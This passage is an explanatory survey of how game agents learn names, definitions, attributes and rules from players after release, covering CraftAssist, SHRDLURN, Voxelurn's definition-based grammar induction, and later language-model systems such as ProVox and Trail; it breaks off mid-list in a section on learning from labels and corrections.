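# How game agents learn new concepts from players after release

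## Agents that are taught by players inside a game

Some computer-controlled characters in games keep learning after release from the people who play alongside them. Such a character is an agent, a program that observes the game world and acts in it. The people are called players, or teachers when an experiment gives them that role. Deployment is the period when real users interact with the agent, after its developers have trained it. During deployment, a player might name a building for the agent, point out that it fetched the wrong tool, build an example of what they want, or just praise it. Researchers in this area want the agent to remember what it learns from these interactions, so that the player does not have to repeat the lesson.

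Much of the early thinking came from a group at Facebook AI Research that worked with Minecraft, a game in which players build with cubic blocks. In *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?*, Szlam, Gray and colleagues (2019) imagine a player who asks an assistant for a tower 15 blocks tall with a giant smiley on top, then interrupts the building to ask for every other block to be red. The assistant works out that the player means the tower under construction, but it does not know what "every other" means, so it asks. The player answers "Let me show you" and stacks blocks of alternating colour, and from then on the assistant can apply the phrase to new objects. The researchers judged this "beyond what we can accomplish with our current technology". The assistant has to recognise that it does not understand the request, identify the unfamiliar phrase, ask about it, and then generalise from a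 single stack of blocks, which is itself hard.

### Why the researchers chose a game

Szlam and colleagues wanted an assistant that could do a very large number of easy tasks, which people would describe in their own words and often badly. Many of those tasks would turn up only a few times in training, or never, so the assistant would have to learn them from a handful of examples while people were using it. The researchers expected it to improve only within the framework its designers gave it. Commercial voice assistants face a similar problem, but their code is proprietary and enormous, and a failed experiment can drive customers away.

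Minecraft removes much of the difficulty. The world is a coarse three-dimensional grid, and each cell holds one of a few hundred materials. The game gives the assistant the type of every block and animal directly, so it does not have to learn to recognize them visually. The physics is simple and programmers can script walking and building, so the hard part of most requests is understanding them. The shared world also helps the assistant interpret unfamiliar words. If a player says "build a smiley", the assistant can infer that a smiley is some arrangement of blocks, because that is what "build" normally produces. It can tie "small" to a count of blocks and "close" to the number of steps it had to walk.

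Minecraft had 91 million monthly players in October 2018, and they already chatted and built things together. A mistake that would not be funny from a banking assistant can be funny in a game. Even so, the researchers expected players to lose patience quickly. They wanted the assistant to respond to feedback immediately, avoid pestering players with questions, and generalize as much as possible from each lesson.

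They also acknowledged that scripts and hand-built parts may never scale, and that an agent may have to learn perception and action from the ground up. But they argued that working out what a person wants is difficult even for an agent that perceives perfectly, and that researchers should work on this problem directly with whatever parts help. Researchers later built an agent on this programme and retrained it in rounds. In each round, they released the agent, collected interactions, retrained it and released it again.

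### What a player can teach

A concept is anything the agent can recognise or use under a name, such as "tower", "red" or "every other". An attribute is a property of one object, as in Szlam and colleagues' example "that house is too big". A relation holds between objects, as in "the window is in the middle of the wall". A rule is a general statement about attributes or relations, such as that every house has a door. Rules apply most widely, since they cover houses that nobody has built yet, so a wrong rule does more damage. Players will rarely disagree about whether a block is red, but whether a house is "too big" depends on who is speaking and what the house is for.

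A second imagined dialogue from the same group shows how a player can use old concepts to teach a new one. The player sends the assistant to "that tower with the gargoyles". The assistant has no entry for gargoyles, but it can see only one tower, so it walks there and asks whether this tower has them. The player says yes. The assistant then asks what a gargoyle is, and the player says it is the monster on top of the tower. The assistant already has the relation "top", so it climbs up and indicates an object, which the player confirms is a gargoyle. The assistant could have learned that a gargoyle is an object made of blocks, rather than a property such as being tall, and gained one example, its rough outline and a link to the word "monster". An agent could also learn this from a large set of labelled objects or from rewards over many sessions of play, but the dialogue would take under a minute.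 The researchers called it "still science fiction" and included it to show how much a cooperative player could convey.

### From a sentence to an action

Grounding means linking a word to the objects, places or actions in the world that it refers to. For example, when a player types "go to the blue house", grounding links "the blue house" to a particular building in the game. *CraftAssist* (Gray, Srinet and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper from the same group, describes an assistant that does this in separate stages.

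1. A semantic parser, here a neural network, turns the sentence into a logical form: a small program in the agent's internal language that expresses what the sentence asks for. This one amounts to "a command; the action is a move; the destination is an object with the colour *blue* and the name *house*".
2. Another component takes the logical form and searches the agent's memory, a database of nearby objects, for one that matches both descriptions. The parser works from the text alone and has no information about which houses exist, so this is where the phrase acquires a location.
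3. The agent creates a Move task with the coordinates of that house, and a path-finding algorithm produces the individual steps.

The logical form contains a pointer to the position of the word "house" in the sentence, rather than the word itself. This lets players teach the agent new names without retraining, even if those words never occurred in the parser's training data. If a player says "that brown thing is a shed", the parser recognises this as information to store, and the agent attaches the tag "shed" to the object in its database. The next time someone says "go to the shed", the parser points to the fourth word, the memory search finds the object with that tag, and the agent goes to it.

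"Every other" was much harder under the same design because it describes how to arrange blocks, while a tag can only attach a word to an object. When players want something that the logical forms cannot express, developers usually have to extend the internal language, write code to carry out the new instruction and add examples to the parser's training data. Of the roughly 829,000 training examples that Gray and colleagues released, 800,000 came from templates and only 708 from people playing with the bot. Errors in one step also cause errors in later steps. If the parser misreads a sentence, the assistant searches for the wrong object, and the player sees only that it walks off in the wrong direction.

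In *CraftAssist*, scripts determine the agent's steps. Many other agents use a learned policy, a function π(*a* | *s*) that gives the probability of taking each action *a* in situation *s*. Teaching such an agent means changing those probabilities, so a player's lesson may change its behaviour without adding any word or rule that a person could look up.

### The teaching signals

Players can teach in at least six ways, and every one of them leaves the agent with something to guess.

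| Signal | What the player does | What the agent can take from it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Picks one of several results that the agent offers | Which reading of the sentence was right | Which word made the difference, and whether a result missing from the list would have been better |
| Definition | Says that a new phrase means a sequence of phrases the agent already understands | An exact meaning, ready for use | Which details may vary, such as the height of a "tower" defined with five red blocks |
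| Label | Says that a particular object is, or is not, an instance of a concept | One positive or negative example | Which property earned the label, and where the concept ends |
| Correction | Signals that something the agent did or believed was wrong, with or without the right answer | That something has to change, and sometimes what | Whether the agent misread the sentence, picked the wrong object or bungled the execution |
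| Demonstration | Performs actions in the world that show what they want | One complete example of success | Whether the colours, the height or the alternation of a stack matters |
| Approval | Expresses pleasure or displeasure at what the agent does | Whether its recent behaviour was welcome | Which action earned the reaction, and whether the player judged it correctly |

Several of these signals have a common mathematical reading. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, build on a formalism that treats demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and direct rewards alike as a person's choice from a set of options. The agent can then look for goals that would make that choice sensible. What differs is the set. A demonstration stands on its own, and the usual assumption is that it shows the best behaviour the player could want,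 which a clumsy player will violate. A correction always refers to something the agent has just done. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) has a compact definition: if ξ is a stretch of the agent's behaviour and Δξ is the player's change to it, the correction means that

ξ + Δξ ≻ ξ,

that is, the player prefers the changed version to the original. It may still be a poor version. An agent that treats every corrected action as ideal has read too much into the signal.

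People teach with more than one kind of signal. In the experiment reported in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played ten games each, with one person teaching the other through messages. Evaluative messages, which praise or criticise, appeared in 63% of episodes, descriptions of what was desirable in 34%, and direct instructions in only 6%. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and switch to evaluation as the learner's score rose. The low figure for instructions may be specific to this game, where spelling out the best route was harder than describing what to look for. The learners were also human, and some of them ignored their teachers. Still, an agent that can use only one kind of signal will probably miss much of what a player offers.

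### Where the agent keeps a lesson

An agent can store a lesson in a model's weights, in explicit rules or a grammar, or in a memory of text or code.

Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. They can store skills that no player could put into words, like the timing of a sword stroke. But training takes many examples, a single lesson is hard to find and delete afterwards, and teaching one skill can change others. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes training one of Google's Gemini models to play 3D games with keyboard and mouse. The finished agent scored about 8% lower than the original model on a coding test, 15% lower on mathematics and 20% lower on science questions. The team regards this loss as minor, and for a game companion it surely is, but the training was not meant to affect those skills.

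An explicit rule, such as a grammar entry that gives the meaning of a new phrase, takes effect immediately, and a person can read and remove it. However, it can express only what the agent's internal language can represent.

An agent can keep a memory of text or code outside its network, as a note, a database record like the "shed" tag, or a small program for a task it has managed before. Adding an entry is quick, but finding the right one later and deciding whether it still applies is harder. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a summary may leave out an exception and that a stored skill may depend on prerequisites that have since changed. It also notes that a person can edit a faulty program, while an unreliable movement policy may need more training.

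An agent may apply a lesson only for the player who taught it. In shared learning, what one player teaches also changes how the agent behaves for other players. Changes to the weights of a common model normally affect everyone, whereas rules and memories can be kept for one player or shared. Sharing makes sense for a fact about the game, which every player would otherwise have to teach again. It makes much less sense for an opinion such as "that house is too big". Sharing also spreads false lessons as readily as true ones.

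### What remains to teach

Agents built on large language models already have most of the vocabulary that the 2019 researchers expected players to supply. When told to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", SIMA 2 goes to the red one. It follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin although its game training was in English, and it chops down a tree when sent an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji. Its predecessor was limited to the words in its own training annotations. With no training in Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories there, compared with 2 for its predecessor. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) reports that four agents finished the game from a random starting world in 27 hours and 14 minutes. The agents wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times, and nobody assigned them roles or wrote game logic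 for them.

A player does not need to explain "every other" or "gargoyle" to a model of this kind, because the knowledge came from training on vast amounts of text and images, not from hand-built language primitives. The sceptics of 2019 were largely right on that point. The case for ready-made parts has held up better for actions. The four Minecraft agents moved their characters through Mineflayer, an existing software library. When the SIMA Team tested Gemini models with no training on game actions, the models succeeded at 3% to 7% of tasks. Slow responses also make it harder to teach in a live game. Luo and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response. It beat a faster model in five of six types of game when the game paused for it, but when the game kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and the faster model averaged 13.5.

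Players still have to supply mostly knowledge that is specific to their own game, such as how new content works. Google DeepMind (2026) says agents could adapt in real time to unpredictable players and to content added after launch, but the SIMA Team concedes that it may be unreasonable to expect an agent to handle new objects and mechanics straight away. An agent can ask a person for help, and *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) describes a Minecraft agent that seeks a little human guidance when its model's fixed knowledge runs out. Agents can also learn through practice. SIMA 2 improved this way at tasks in an unfamiliar Viking survival game, with a Gemini model scoring its attempts.

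Practice helps much less with conventions and preferences. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, a move can carry a hidden message, and two partners may read the same move differently until they agree on a convention. Metz and colleagues give a similar example of a household robot, which may arrive fully trained but still have to learn where its new owners want things put away.

The simplest thing a player can teach an agent is a name. *MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Minecraft companion that a player can tell to "remember this as weapon_storage". When the player later asks for a pickaxe, the companion is meant to go there, ask whether iron or diamond will do, and save the answer as a preference. Eight experienced players tried the system with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 71 of 216 subtasks failed, most often because of faulty code. A newer model would presumably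 write better code. One participant's request was more relevant to teaching: "If I correct it once, it should remember next time." The system stored names and preferences, but its ability to generalise a correction to later sessions was limited.

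## Learning a player's language from choices and definitions

An agent can start with no vocabulary and still learn to follow a player's instructions, as long as it can act and the player can respond to the results. Researchers at Stanford University demonstrated this in two block-building games. In SHRDLURN (2016), players taught the agent by picking the result they wanted from a list. Its successor, Voxelurn (2017), also let players define a new phrase using phrases the agent already understood. Language models already know most of the words these players had to teach, but recent robots and assistants still have to learn what a particular person means by a word. Some of them do this with techniques from Voxelurn. The two older systems are also simple enough that a reader can trace how a typed phrase changes the agent's behaviour.

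### Choosing a result from a list

In *Learning Language Games through Interaction*, Wang, Liang and Manning (2016) designed SHRDLURN so that players had to teach the agent a language to do well. The player sees a row of stacks of coloured blocks and a goal arrangement, but only the agent can move the blocks, and it cannot see the goal. The player types a phrase such as "remove red", in any language they like, and the agent offers a ranked list of arrangements it could produce. The player scrolls down to the intended one and selects it. The blocks then change to that arrangement, and the agent learns from the selection.

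The agent starts with a set of possible actions but no words. Its internal language can refer to all the stacks, to those with a certain colour on top, to the leftmost or rightmost of a group, or to the stacks outside a group. The agent can then add a block to each of those stacks or remove its top block. For example, the logical form remove(leftmost(with(red))) takes the top block off the leftmost stack that has red on top. Players see only the resulting arrangements and have to discover what the agent can do.

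When a phrase *x* arrives, the semantic parser builds candidate logical forms of up to eight parts and keeps the 100 best of each size. It gives each candidate *z* a probability using a log-linear model:

*p*θ(*z* | *x*) ∝ exp(θ · φ(*x*, *z*))

Here φ(*x*, *z*) is a list of features, each pairing a piece of the phrase with a piece of the logical form. One feature is present when the phrase contains "remove" and the logical form contains the action remove. Another pairs the word "remove" with the colour red. The vector θ holds one weight per feature. A candidate's score is the sum of the weights of its features, and the formula turns these scores into probabilities. All the weights start at zero, so the first list of candidates is in no useful order.

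The player's choice identifies an arrangement, and several logical forms may lead to it. If the leftmost stack happens to be the only one with red on top, "take a block from the leftmost stack" and "take a block from the red stack" have the same result. The agent therefore minimises a loss that counts all of them as possible explanations:

ℓ(θ) = −log Σ *p*θ(*z* | *x*) + λ‖θ‖₁

The sum runs over every candidate *z* that turns the current arrangement into the chosen one. The last term penalises large weights, which pushes the weights of useless features towards zero.

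After each choice, the agent makes a single gradient update. Leaving the penalty aside, the update moves the weights in the direction

E[φ | the chosen arrangement] − E[φ],

which is the average feature list of the candidates that produce the chosen arrangement, minus the average over all candidates. Features that are more common among the successful candidates gain weight. The update method, AdaGrad, keeps a separate step size for each feature, so the weights for a rare word can still move quickly after those for common words have settled. The ambiguity also tends to resolve itself during play. If the player later types "remove red" when the red stack is on the right, the "leftmost" explanation no longer produces the chosen arrangement and loses weight.

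To order the list, the agent ranks each arrangement by the single most probable logical form that leads to it. Wang and colleagues also tried adding up the probabilities of all such forms, as the loss does, but this gave too much weight to arrangements with empty stacks, because many different actions can end that way.

### "Remove red" and "remove cyan"

This method makes a mistake that most people would not. Suppose a new player types "remove red" and selects the right arrangement. The agent strengthens the link between the word "red" and the colour red, but also between the word "remove" and the colour red, since they occurred together too. The player then types "remove cyan". The agent has no weights for "cyan", and "remove" now counts in favour of red, so it ranks removing the red blocks first.

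A person would probably reason that a player who wanted to remove more red blocks would have typed "remove red" again. Psychologists have found a similar tendency in children, who often reject a second name for a familiar object and assume that the new word refers to something else. They call this mutual exclusivity. Wang and colleagues reproduced it with a model of pragmatics, the study of how listeners work out what a speaker intends. The agent models a speaker *S* who chooses phrases that a literal listener would understand, and then interprets the player's phrase as a listener *L* who expects such a speaker:

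*S*(*x* | *z*) ∝ (*p*θ(*z* | *x*) *p*(*x*))^β

*L*(*z* | *x*) ∝ *S*(*x* | *z*) *p*(*z*)

The terms *p*(*x*) and *p*(*z*) are the prior probabilities of phrases and actions, and β sets how strongly the speaker prefers the clearest phrase. If β is 1 and all phrases and actions are equally likely beforehand, the calculation only requires rescaling a table twice. The paper gives this example, in which the agent has seen one instance of "remove red":

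| Stage | Phrase | Remove red | Remove cyan | Other actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener *p*θ | "remove red" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Literal listener *p*θ | "remove cyan" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Speaker *S* | "remove red" | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Speaker *S* | "remove cyan" | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pragmatic listener *L* | "remove red" | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Pragmatic listener *L* | "remove cyan" | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

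The literal listener gives a probability of 0.60 to the wrong reading of "remove cyan", which is to remove red blocks. To get the speaker's probabilities, the agent rescales each column to add up to 1. A speaker who wants to remove red blocks would say "remove red" with probability 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.60) = 0.57 and "remove cyan" with probability 0.43. A speaker who wants to remove cyan blocks would say "remove cyan" with probability 0.20 / (0.10 + 0.20) = 0.67. The agent then rescales each row. For "remove cyan", the red reading drops from 0.60 to 0.43 / (0.43 + 0.67 + 0.67) = 0.24, and the cyan reading rises from 0.20 to 0.38.

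The cyan reading is now tied with the other actions, so the agent has learned only that red is an unlikely answer, not what "cyan" means. The player still has to find the right arrangement and select it. The pragmatic reasoning changes the order of the list but not the weight updates, and with enough data the literal and pragmatic listeners converge.

The speaker's probabilities depend on every phrase the player might have typed, which the agent cannot list. The agent instead uses the phrases it has already seen in the game, and keeps a running total so it does not have to parse them all again at every turn.

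### Which players taught well

Wang and colleagues paid 100 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk three dollars each to play. Every player began with an untrained agent and completed 50 tasks, which became harder in five stages. The early tasks needed only simple actions, so players could teach colours and other basic words first. Players produced 10,223 phrases in total and accepted an arrangement for 8,874 of them. A game took about 89 phrases and roughly an hour.

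The researchers measured how often the agent's best guess, made before it learned from the player's choice, matched that choice. For the ten most successful players, this accuracy was 25.4% for an agent that only memorised whole phrases and 48.6% for the full log-linear model. Pragmatic reasoning raised it to 52.8%, a gain of about four percentage points (the 8% given in the paper is the relative gain). Across all 100 players, pragmatics added only half a point, from 33.3% to 33.8%. It did not help the less consistent players and sometimes made the agent worse for them, because it assumes that a new phrase signals a new meaning, which is wrong when a player alternates between "remove" and "discard".

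The best teachers used short phrases with a fixed vocabulary and word order, and built longer instructions out of the same words. Many players moved towards this style during the game, for example by shortening "Remove the red ones" to "Remove red". One player used "the" in each of the first 20 phrases and in none of the last 75. The choice of language mattered less. One person taught the agent Polish, and five invented languages that were more precise than ordinary English.

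Players did not have to match the agent's internal language exactly. That language has no numbers, yet seven of the top ten players used them. When one typed "rem blk pos 1", the agent could learn to read "pos 1" as "leftmost". Players who described the arrangement they wanted ("red orange red"), or who used coordinates such as "row two column two", did badly. So did three players who left out spaces, because the parser splits phrases at spaces and treated "orangeonorangerightmost" as one unfamiliar word.

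Another 22 players taught the agent nothing useful. They typed single letters or phrases such as "how are you", and finished the game by scrolling an average of 21.6 places per phrase, compared with 7.4 for everyone else. Since the researchers ranked players by how little they scrolled, a "good teacher" here is someone whose phrasing suited this learning method. Different phrasing might have worked better with an agent that used different features.

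### Teaching by definition

Scrolling works in SHRDLURN because every possible result appears in the first 125 places of the list. It becomes impractical when players want to build something elaborate. A small palm tree fits in a box of 3 × 3 × 4 cells, and with about 10 colours available, there are roughly 10³⁶ ways to fill that box. Even a good ranking could not reliably place the right tree high enough in the list for a player to scroll to it.

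In *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning*, Wang, Ginn and colleagues (2017) therefore gave Voxelurn a small programming language to begin with. Players build with coloured cubes called voxels, and most commands act on a selection, a set of positions that works like a cursor. Typing "select left" moves the selection, and "repeat 3 [add red top]" runs a command three times. The core language also has conditions, loops and expressions such as "has color red". It is precise but awkward, and players gradually replace it with their own definitions.

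The process runs as a loop:

1. The player types a phrase. If the agent can parse it, it offers the possible results, and the player can accept one. The agent carries it out and updates its weights with the same kind of loss as in SHRDLURN.
2. If the agent cannot parse the phrase, or the player rejects all the results, it asks for a definition. The player enters a sequence of other phrases that together do what the new phrase should do.
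3. If the agent cannot parse one of those phrases either, it asks the player to define that one too, and so on down to the core language.
4. If a phrase in the definition has several readings, the player has to choose one before continuing. This stops an ambiguity in one phrase from spreading into the new one.
5. When the player accepts the whole sequence, the agent turns the definition into grammar rules that it can use from then on.

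Players can also build something first and name it afterwards. In the paper's main example, a player defines "add palm tree" as "brown trunk height 3", "go to top of tree" and "add leaves here". The agent understands none of these, so the player defines them as well. They define "brown trunk height 3" as "add brown top 3 times", and define that as "repeat 3 [add brown top]". "Go to top of tree" becomes a command that selects the highest brown voxels.

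That last definition works for one tree on an empty field. If a taller brown tower stood nearby, the same command would select the top of the tower. Voxelurn partly addresses this by letting a command apply either to the whole scene or only to the current selection. When the player does not specify, the agent considers both readings and learns which one players tend to want. Restricting a command to the selection was the most strongly favoured option.

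### From one definition to a general rule

A programmer who writes a function has to say which parts can change. Voxelurn's players just give an example with particular values, and the agent works out what to generalise. Suppose a player defines "add red top times 3" as "repeat 3 [add red top]". The agent can derive two rules:

*A* → add *C* *D* times *N*, meaning repeat *N* [add *C* *D*]

*A* → *A* times *N*, meaning repeat *N* [*A*]

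*C* stands for a colour, *D* for a direction, *N* for a number and *A* for any action. The first rule lets the agent follow "add blue left times 5". The second also covers "move left times 4", although the definition did not include moving.

To find these rules, the agent fully parses the known phrases in the definition and parses the new phrase as far as it can. It then looks for pieces of the new phrase that mean the same as a piece of the definition. Here, "red", "top" and "3" all match, and so does "add red top" as a whole. Each match could be replaced by a blank. The agent has to choose a set of matches that do not overlap, and different choices lead to different rules.

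Always replacing the largest match would cause mistakes. If a player defines "add red left and here" as "add red left; add red", the largest match is "add red left". Replacing it with a blank, *A*, gives the rule "*A* and here", meaning "*A*; add red". If someone later typed "add blue left and here", the agent would add a blue voxel on the left and a red one at the current position. The correct rule leaves blanks only for the colour and the direction.

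Voxelurn always creates a cautious rule from a player's definition, replacing only colours, numbers and directions. It also creates a more ambitious rule from the set of matches that scores highest under its current model. The ambitious rule may be wrong, but it loses weight if players keep rejecting its results, and the agent may then derive a different rule from an identical definition.

Sometimes a new phrase contains a word with no match in its definition. If a player defines "move up" as "move top", the agent matches "move" with "move" and infers that "up" means "top". It does this only when the definition is a single phrase and all but one or two words match. If a player defines "add green monster" with a long series of building steps, the agent can't match the words this way, so it learns only that particular monster.

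The method can fail in ways that players would find hard to diagnose. One person defined "3 tall 9 wide white tower centered here", but the numbers in the phrase did not match those in the steps, so the agent could not identify what to vary. Another taught it "black 10x10x10 frame", and the agent failed to split "10x10x10" into three numbers. Both definitions presumably worked when repeated word for word and would fail only when someone asked for a different size.

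### What the Voxelurn players built

Seventy workers qualified by copying a structure exactly, which ensured that they knew some of the core language. Of these, 42 went on to build whatever they liked. Over three days they made 230 structures, including a deer and a scene from the film *Monsters, Inc.* The agent derived 2,817 grammar rules from their 2,495 definitions, compared with fewer than 100 rules in the core language.

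Of all the phrases whose results players accepted, 72.9% relied on rules that players had taught, and the share was 85.9% among the last 10,000. Programs also became longer relative to the phrases that triggered them, which suggests that players were doing more with each phrase as time went on.

These percentages show that players preferred the taught language once they had it. They are less useful for measuring how far the language had grown, because an abbreviation counts as much as a definition for a castle. Many definitions were simple shortcuts, such as "l" or "<" for "select left". The researchers also rewarded teaching by paying bonuses to players whose definitions others used and giving daily prizes for structures in categories such as bridges and monsters. Wang, Ginn and colleagues point out that about 20% of the structures fell outside the prize categories and that players defined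 many complex objects that others rarely used. But the experiment had no comparison group that built with the core language alone, so it does not measure how much time or effort the definitions saved.

### Sharing a language among players

SHRDLURN gave each player a private agent, while all Voxelurn players taught a shared agent and could use a phrase as soon as anyone had defined it. Later players therefore needed to learn less of the core language, but they also inherited other people's bad definitions, so the agent had to learn whose definitions to favour.

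It did this by extending the log-linear model. The probability of a reading depends on the person typing as well as on the phrase, and the features include:

- who wrote each rule, so that a player whose definitions other people accept gains weight everywhere;
- the pairing of a rule's author with the current player, so that one person's rules can rank highly for players with a similar style and low for others;
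- whether the current player wrote the rule;
- whether anyone has used the rule again, and whether someone other than its author has done so.

The learned weights reflected real differences between players. One player had defined many phrases that were a single short token, and that player's author feature received the most negative weight. Some pairs of players had large positive weights and others large negative ones. These weights separate careless or idiosyncratic definitions from useful ones, but they depend on players choosing honestly, and someone trying to sabotage the shared language would not.

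The researchers made the core language impossible to redefine rather than relying on weights. When they had allowed redefinition, "red" came to mean many different colours, and the resulting ambiguities "propagated uncontrollably". Ambiguities spread because definitions build on one another. If "red" has two meanings, every phrase defined with it has at least two readings, and a phrase that combines three such words can have eight. Even with the core protected, the average phrase had 8.73 readings by the end, compared with one for a phrase in the core language at the start. But players could always fall back on a core command and know what it would do.

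The protection does not cover anything players add. Two people can define "tower" differently, so the agent has to use the weights and the results the current player accepts to guess which tower that player wants.

### What language models already understand

In *VoxelCodeBench*, Zheng and Bordes (2026) gave language models the documentation for a 47-function 3D building tool, a few short examples and a request in ordinary English. The tool's source code is not public, so the models probably had not memorised how to use it. Across 220 tasks, human judges found that GPT-5 produced the right shape 87.9% of the time. A player no longer has to spend an hour teaching such a model "remove red", or define "up" as "top".

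An agent that knows the words in a request may still build the wrong thing. *MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in Minecraft on 723 construction requests, such as arched bridges and houses with a given number of rooms. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro used the right materials in 70% to 93% of cases but got the shape right in only 50% to 56%, while people scored 99%. Newer models have since replaced all three and would probably do better. Still, the results suggest one advantage of a stored definition, because once a Voxelurn player had defined an arch they liked, the agent could rebuild it from the same instructions each time.

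### What players still have to define

People still disagree about what ordinary words should make an agent do. Some of the clearest evidence comes from robots that learn new commands from their users. *Vocal Sandbox* (Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2024) reports that users taught a robot 17 new high-level behaviours over 23 hours of interaction. *ProVox* (Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2025), which builds on that system, explains how the teaching works. If a user says "Pack the Rice Krispies in the lunchbox" and the robot has no such command, the user breaks the request down into picking up the item, going to the lunch bag and letting go. An algorithm like the one used in Voxelurn then replaces the Rice Krispies with a blank, creating a function for packing any object. The language model adds a name and a description so it can recognise when to use the function later.

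ProVox lets users define commands before the robot starts work. When 26 people did this for a bagging task, they created 39 behaviours with 33 different names. Five people chose the name "pack", but their definitions contained three different sequences of actions. One user in the paper's illustrations wants the robot to complete the whole movement, while another wants it to stop above the object first so they can check that it will grasp the right one. Both are using the word correctly, so a more capable model would not remove this disagreement.

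The definitions also helped the robot plan. Given only a neutral goal and its built-in commands, the language model suggested an average of 0.44 useful actions. This rose to 2.76 with the user's commands and to 8.96 when it also had the user's description of the goal. In a second study, nine people packed three lunch bags in an average of 11.6 minutes with ProVox, compared with 19.0 minutes with the older system. Including the 5.6 minutes they spent setting up ProVox reduces the time saved from about 39% to about 9%, although people would only need to set it up once, and the setup would take up a smaller share of a longer task.

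An agent can also create commands without asking for definitions. *SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026) describes a robot-programming system that starts with five basic functions and saves every program that passes its checks. A search algorithm finds sequences that recur in those programs and turns them into new commands, which a language model names. The 12 people who tried the system did not have to write any definitions. But the algorithm can only find patterns in what the user has already requested, and it favours those that make the stored programs shorter. A player who wants "fortify" to mean something specific will usually teach it to the agent faster by defining it.

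### Keeping a private meaning stable

The easiest way to teach a language model a private term is to put the definition in its prompt, the text it receives before it responds. This works, but the model may not always follow the definition. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) took 870 pairs of words and told a model to interpret one word in each pair as the other. In one example, the model reads that "letter" should mean "mouse" and then has to finish a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and grey. On average across the pairs, the redefinition raised the probability of the substitute word ("letter" in the example) from 0% to 59% and cut that of the normal word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

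When the researchers then inserted an ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs between the definition and the test, the effect reversed and the model preferred "mouse" again. The inserted sentence did not mention the definition and contained no instruction to drop it, and it had little effect when there was no definition. The study covers only Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model from an earlier generation, and larger models may retain definitions better. The problem would matter in a game, where players teach a private term and then keep chatting in normal English. A Voxelurn rule also competes with other readings, but an unrelated remark does not change it.

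Two recent approaches store the new meaning outside the conversation. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes one that adds a new word to the model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word. Training requires examples of how the model should respond when the word appears, but not a written definition. In this version, the model can read the new word but cannot use it in its replies.

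The other approach keeps a separate record for each user. In *Trail*, Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026) built a smart-home assistant that users can tell to "call the hallway light the front light". The assistant links the new name to a device in the house and asks for clarification if it cannot identify one. Users can correct or delete a name later. In simulated conversations, it handled 75.6% of the requests that depended on something said earlier, compared with 42.5% for a fine-tuned language model that received the whole conversation. Separate records also avoid the conflict over "tower" in Voxelurn, but each member of the household has to teach the assistant separately.

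### Settling on shorthand together

SHRDLURN players shortened their phrases as the agent learned, and people do the same with each other. After discussing an odd-looking figure a few times, two partners may call it "the ice skater". *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5 could take part in forming such short names. Partners took turns describing one of ten abstract figures so that the other could pick it out, and both learned after each of the 50 rounds whether the choice was right.

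Pairs of people improved from 81% to 93% accuracy while cutting their descriptions from 20 words to 6. Two copies of GPT-5 improved from 56% to 99%, but their descriptions stayed at almost 60 words. Pairs of one person and GPT-5 started at 54% and reached only about 70%. In these pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not adopt. When GPT-5 was describing a figure to a person, it was no more likely to reuse its previous description if that description had worked than if it had failed.

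Style explains only part of the gap between mixed pairs and pairs of people. In a second experiment, the researchers told the model to use comparisons and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Its messages became as short as a person's and accuracy improved slightly, but mixed pairs still did much worse. GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting in these tests, and newer models may do better. Jones and colleagues suspect that partners must see the figures in similar ways before they can agree on names for them.

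Abbreviations also cause trouble for assistants with stored memories. *PEC-Home* (2026) reports that when home assistants' memories included irrelevant entries, the assistants became less accurate as users' commands grew shorter. An agent that has been taught a lot by a player may therefore misread the shorthand that the teaching was meant to allow.

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, rewarded models both for being understood and for keeping their messages short. The trained models formed conventions that human listeners could follow, which the untrained models had failed to do. In those tests, the model always spoke to a human listener. A game agent learning from a player also needs to understand shorthand that the player invents.

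## Learning attributes, relations and rules from labels and corrections

A player can define a new phrase only in terms of things the agent already knows. Telling an agent that a dump truck is a truck with a dumper does not help if the agent cannot recognize a dumper. Somebody has to label one by pointing to it and naming it. Even then, the player may reject the truck the agent builds because it breaks a rule the agent has never heard. The agent can learn such rules from the player's corrections.

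*Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes an agent that learns from both labels and corrections while it assembles toy trucks on a simulated tabletop. At the start it can plan and carry out basic actions, but it doesn't know the names of the parts, how a truck fits together or the rules about which trucks are correct. It cannot discover these rules by testing which parts fit, because the rules are conventions, and two parts that join perfectly may still make an invalid truck. Players who insist that every tower in their town has a red roof have made the same kind of rule.

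### Building the first dump truck

Suppose the agent has put together a few ordinary trucks but has never heard of a dump truck or a dumper. An episode could then go like this:

1. The teacher asks for a dump truck. The agent reports that it does not know what that is, and the teacher defines it as a truck with a dumper. If the agent did not know how to join the parts either, the teacher would demonstrate the whole assembly instead.
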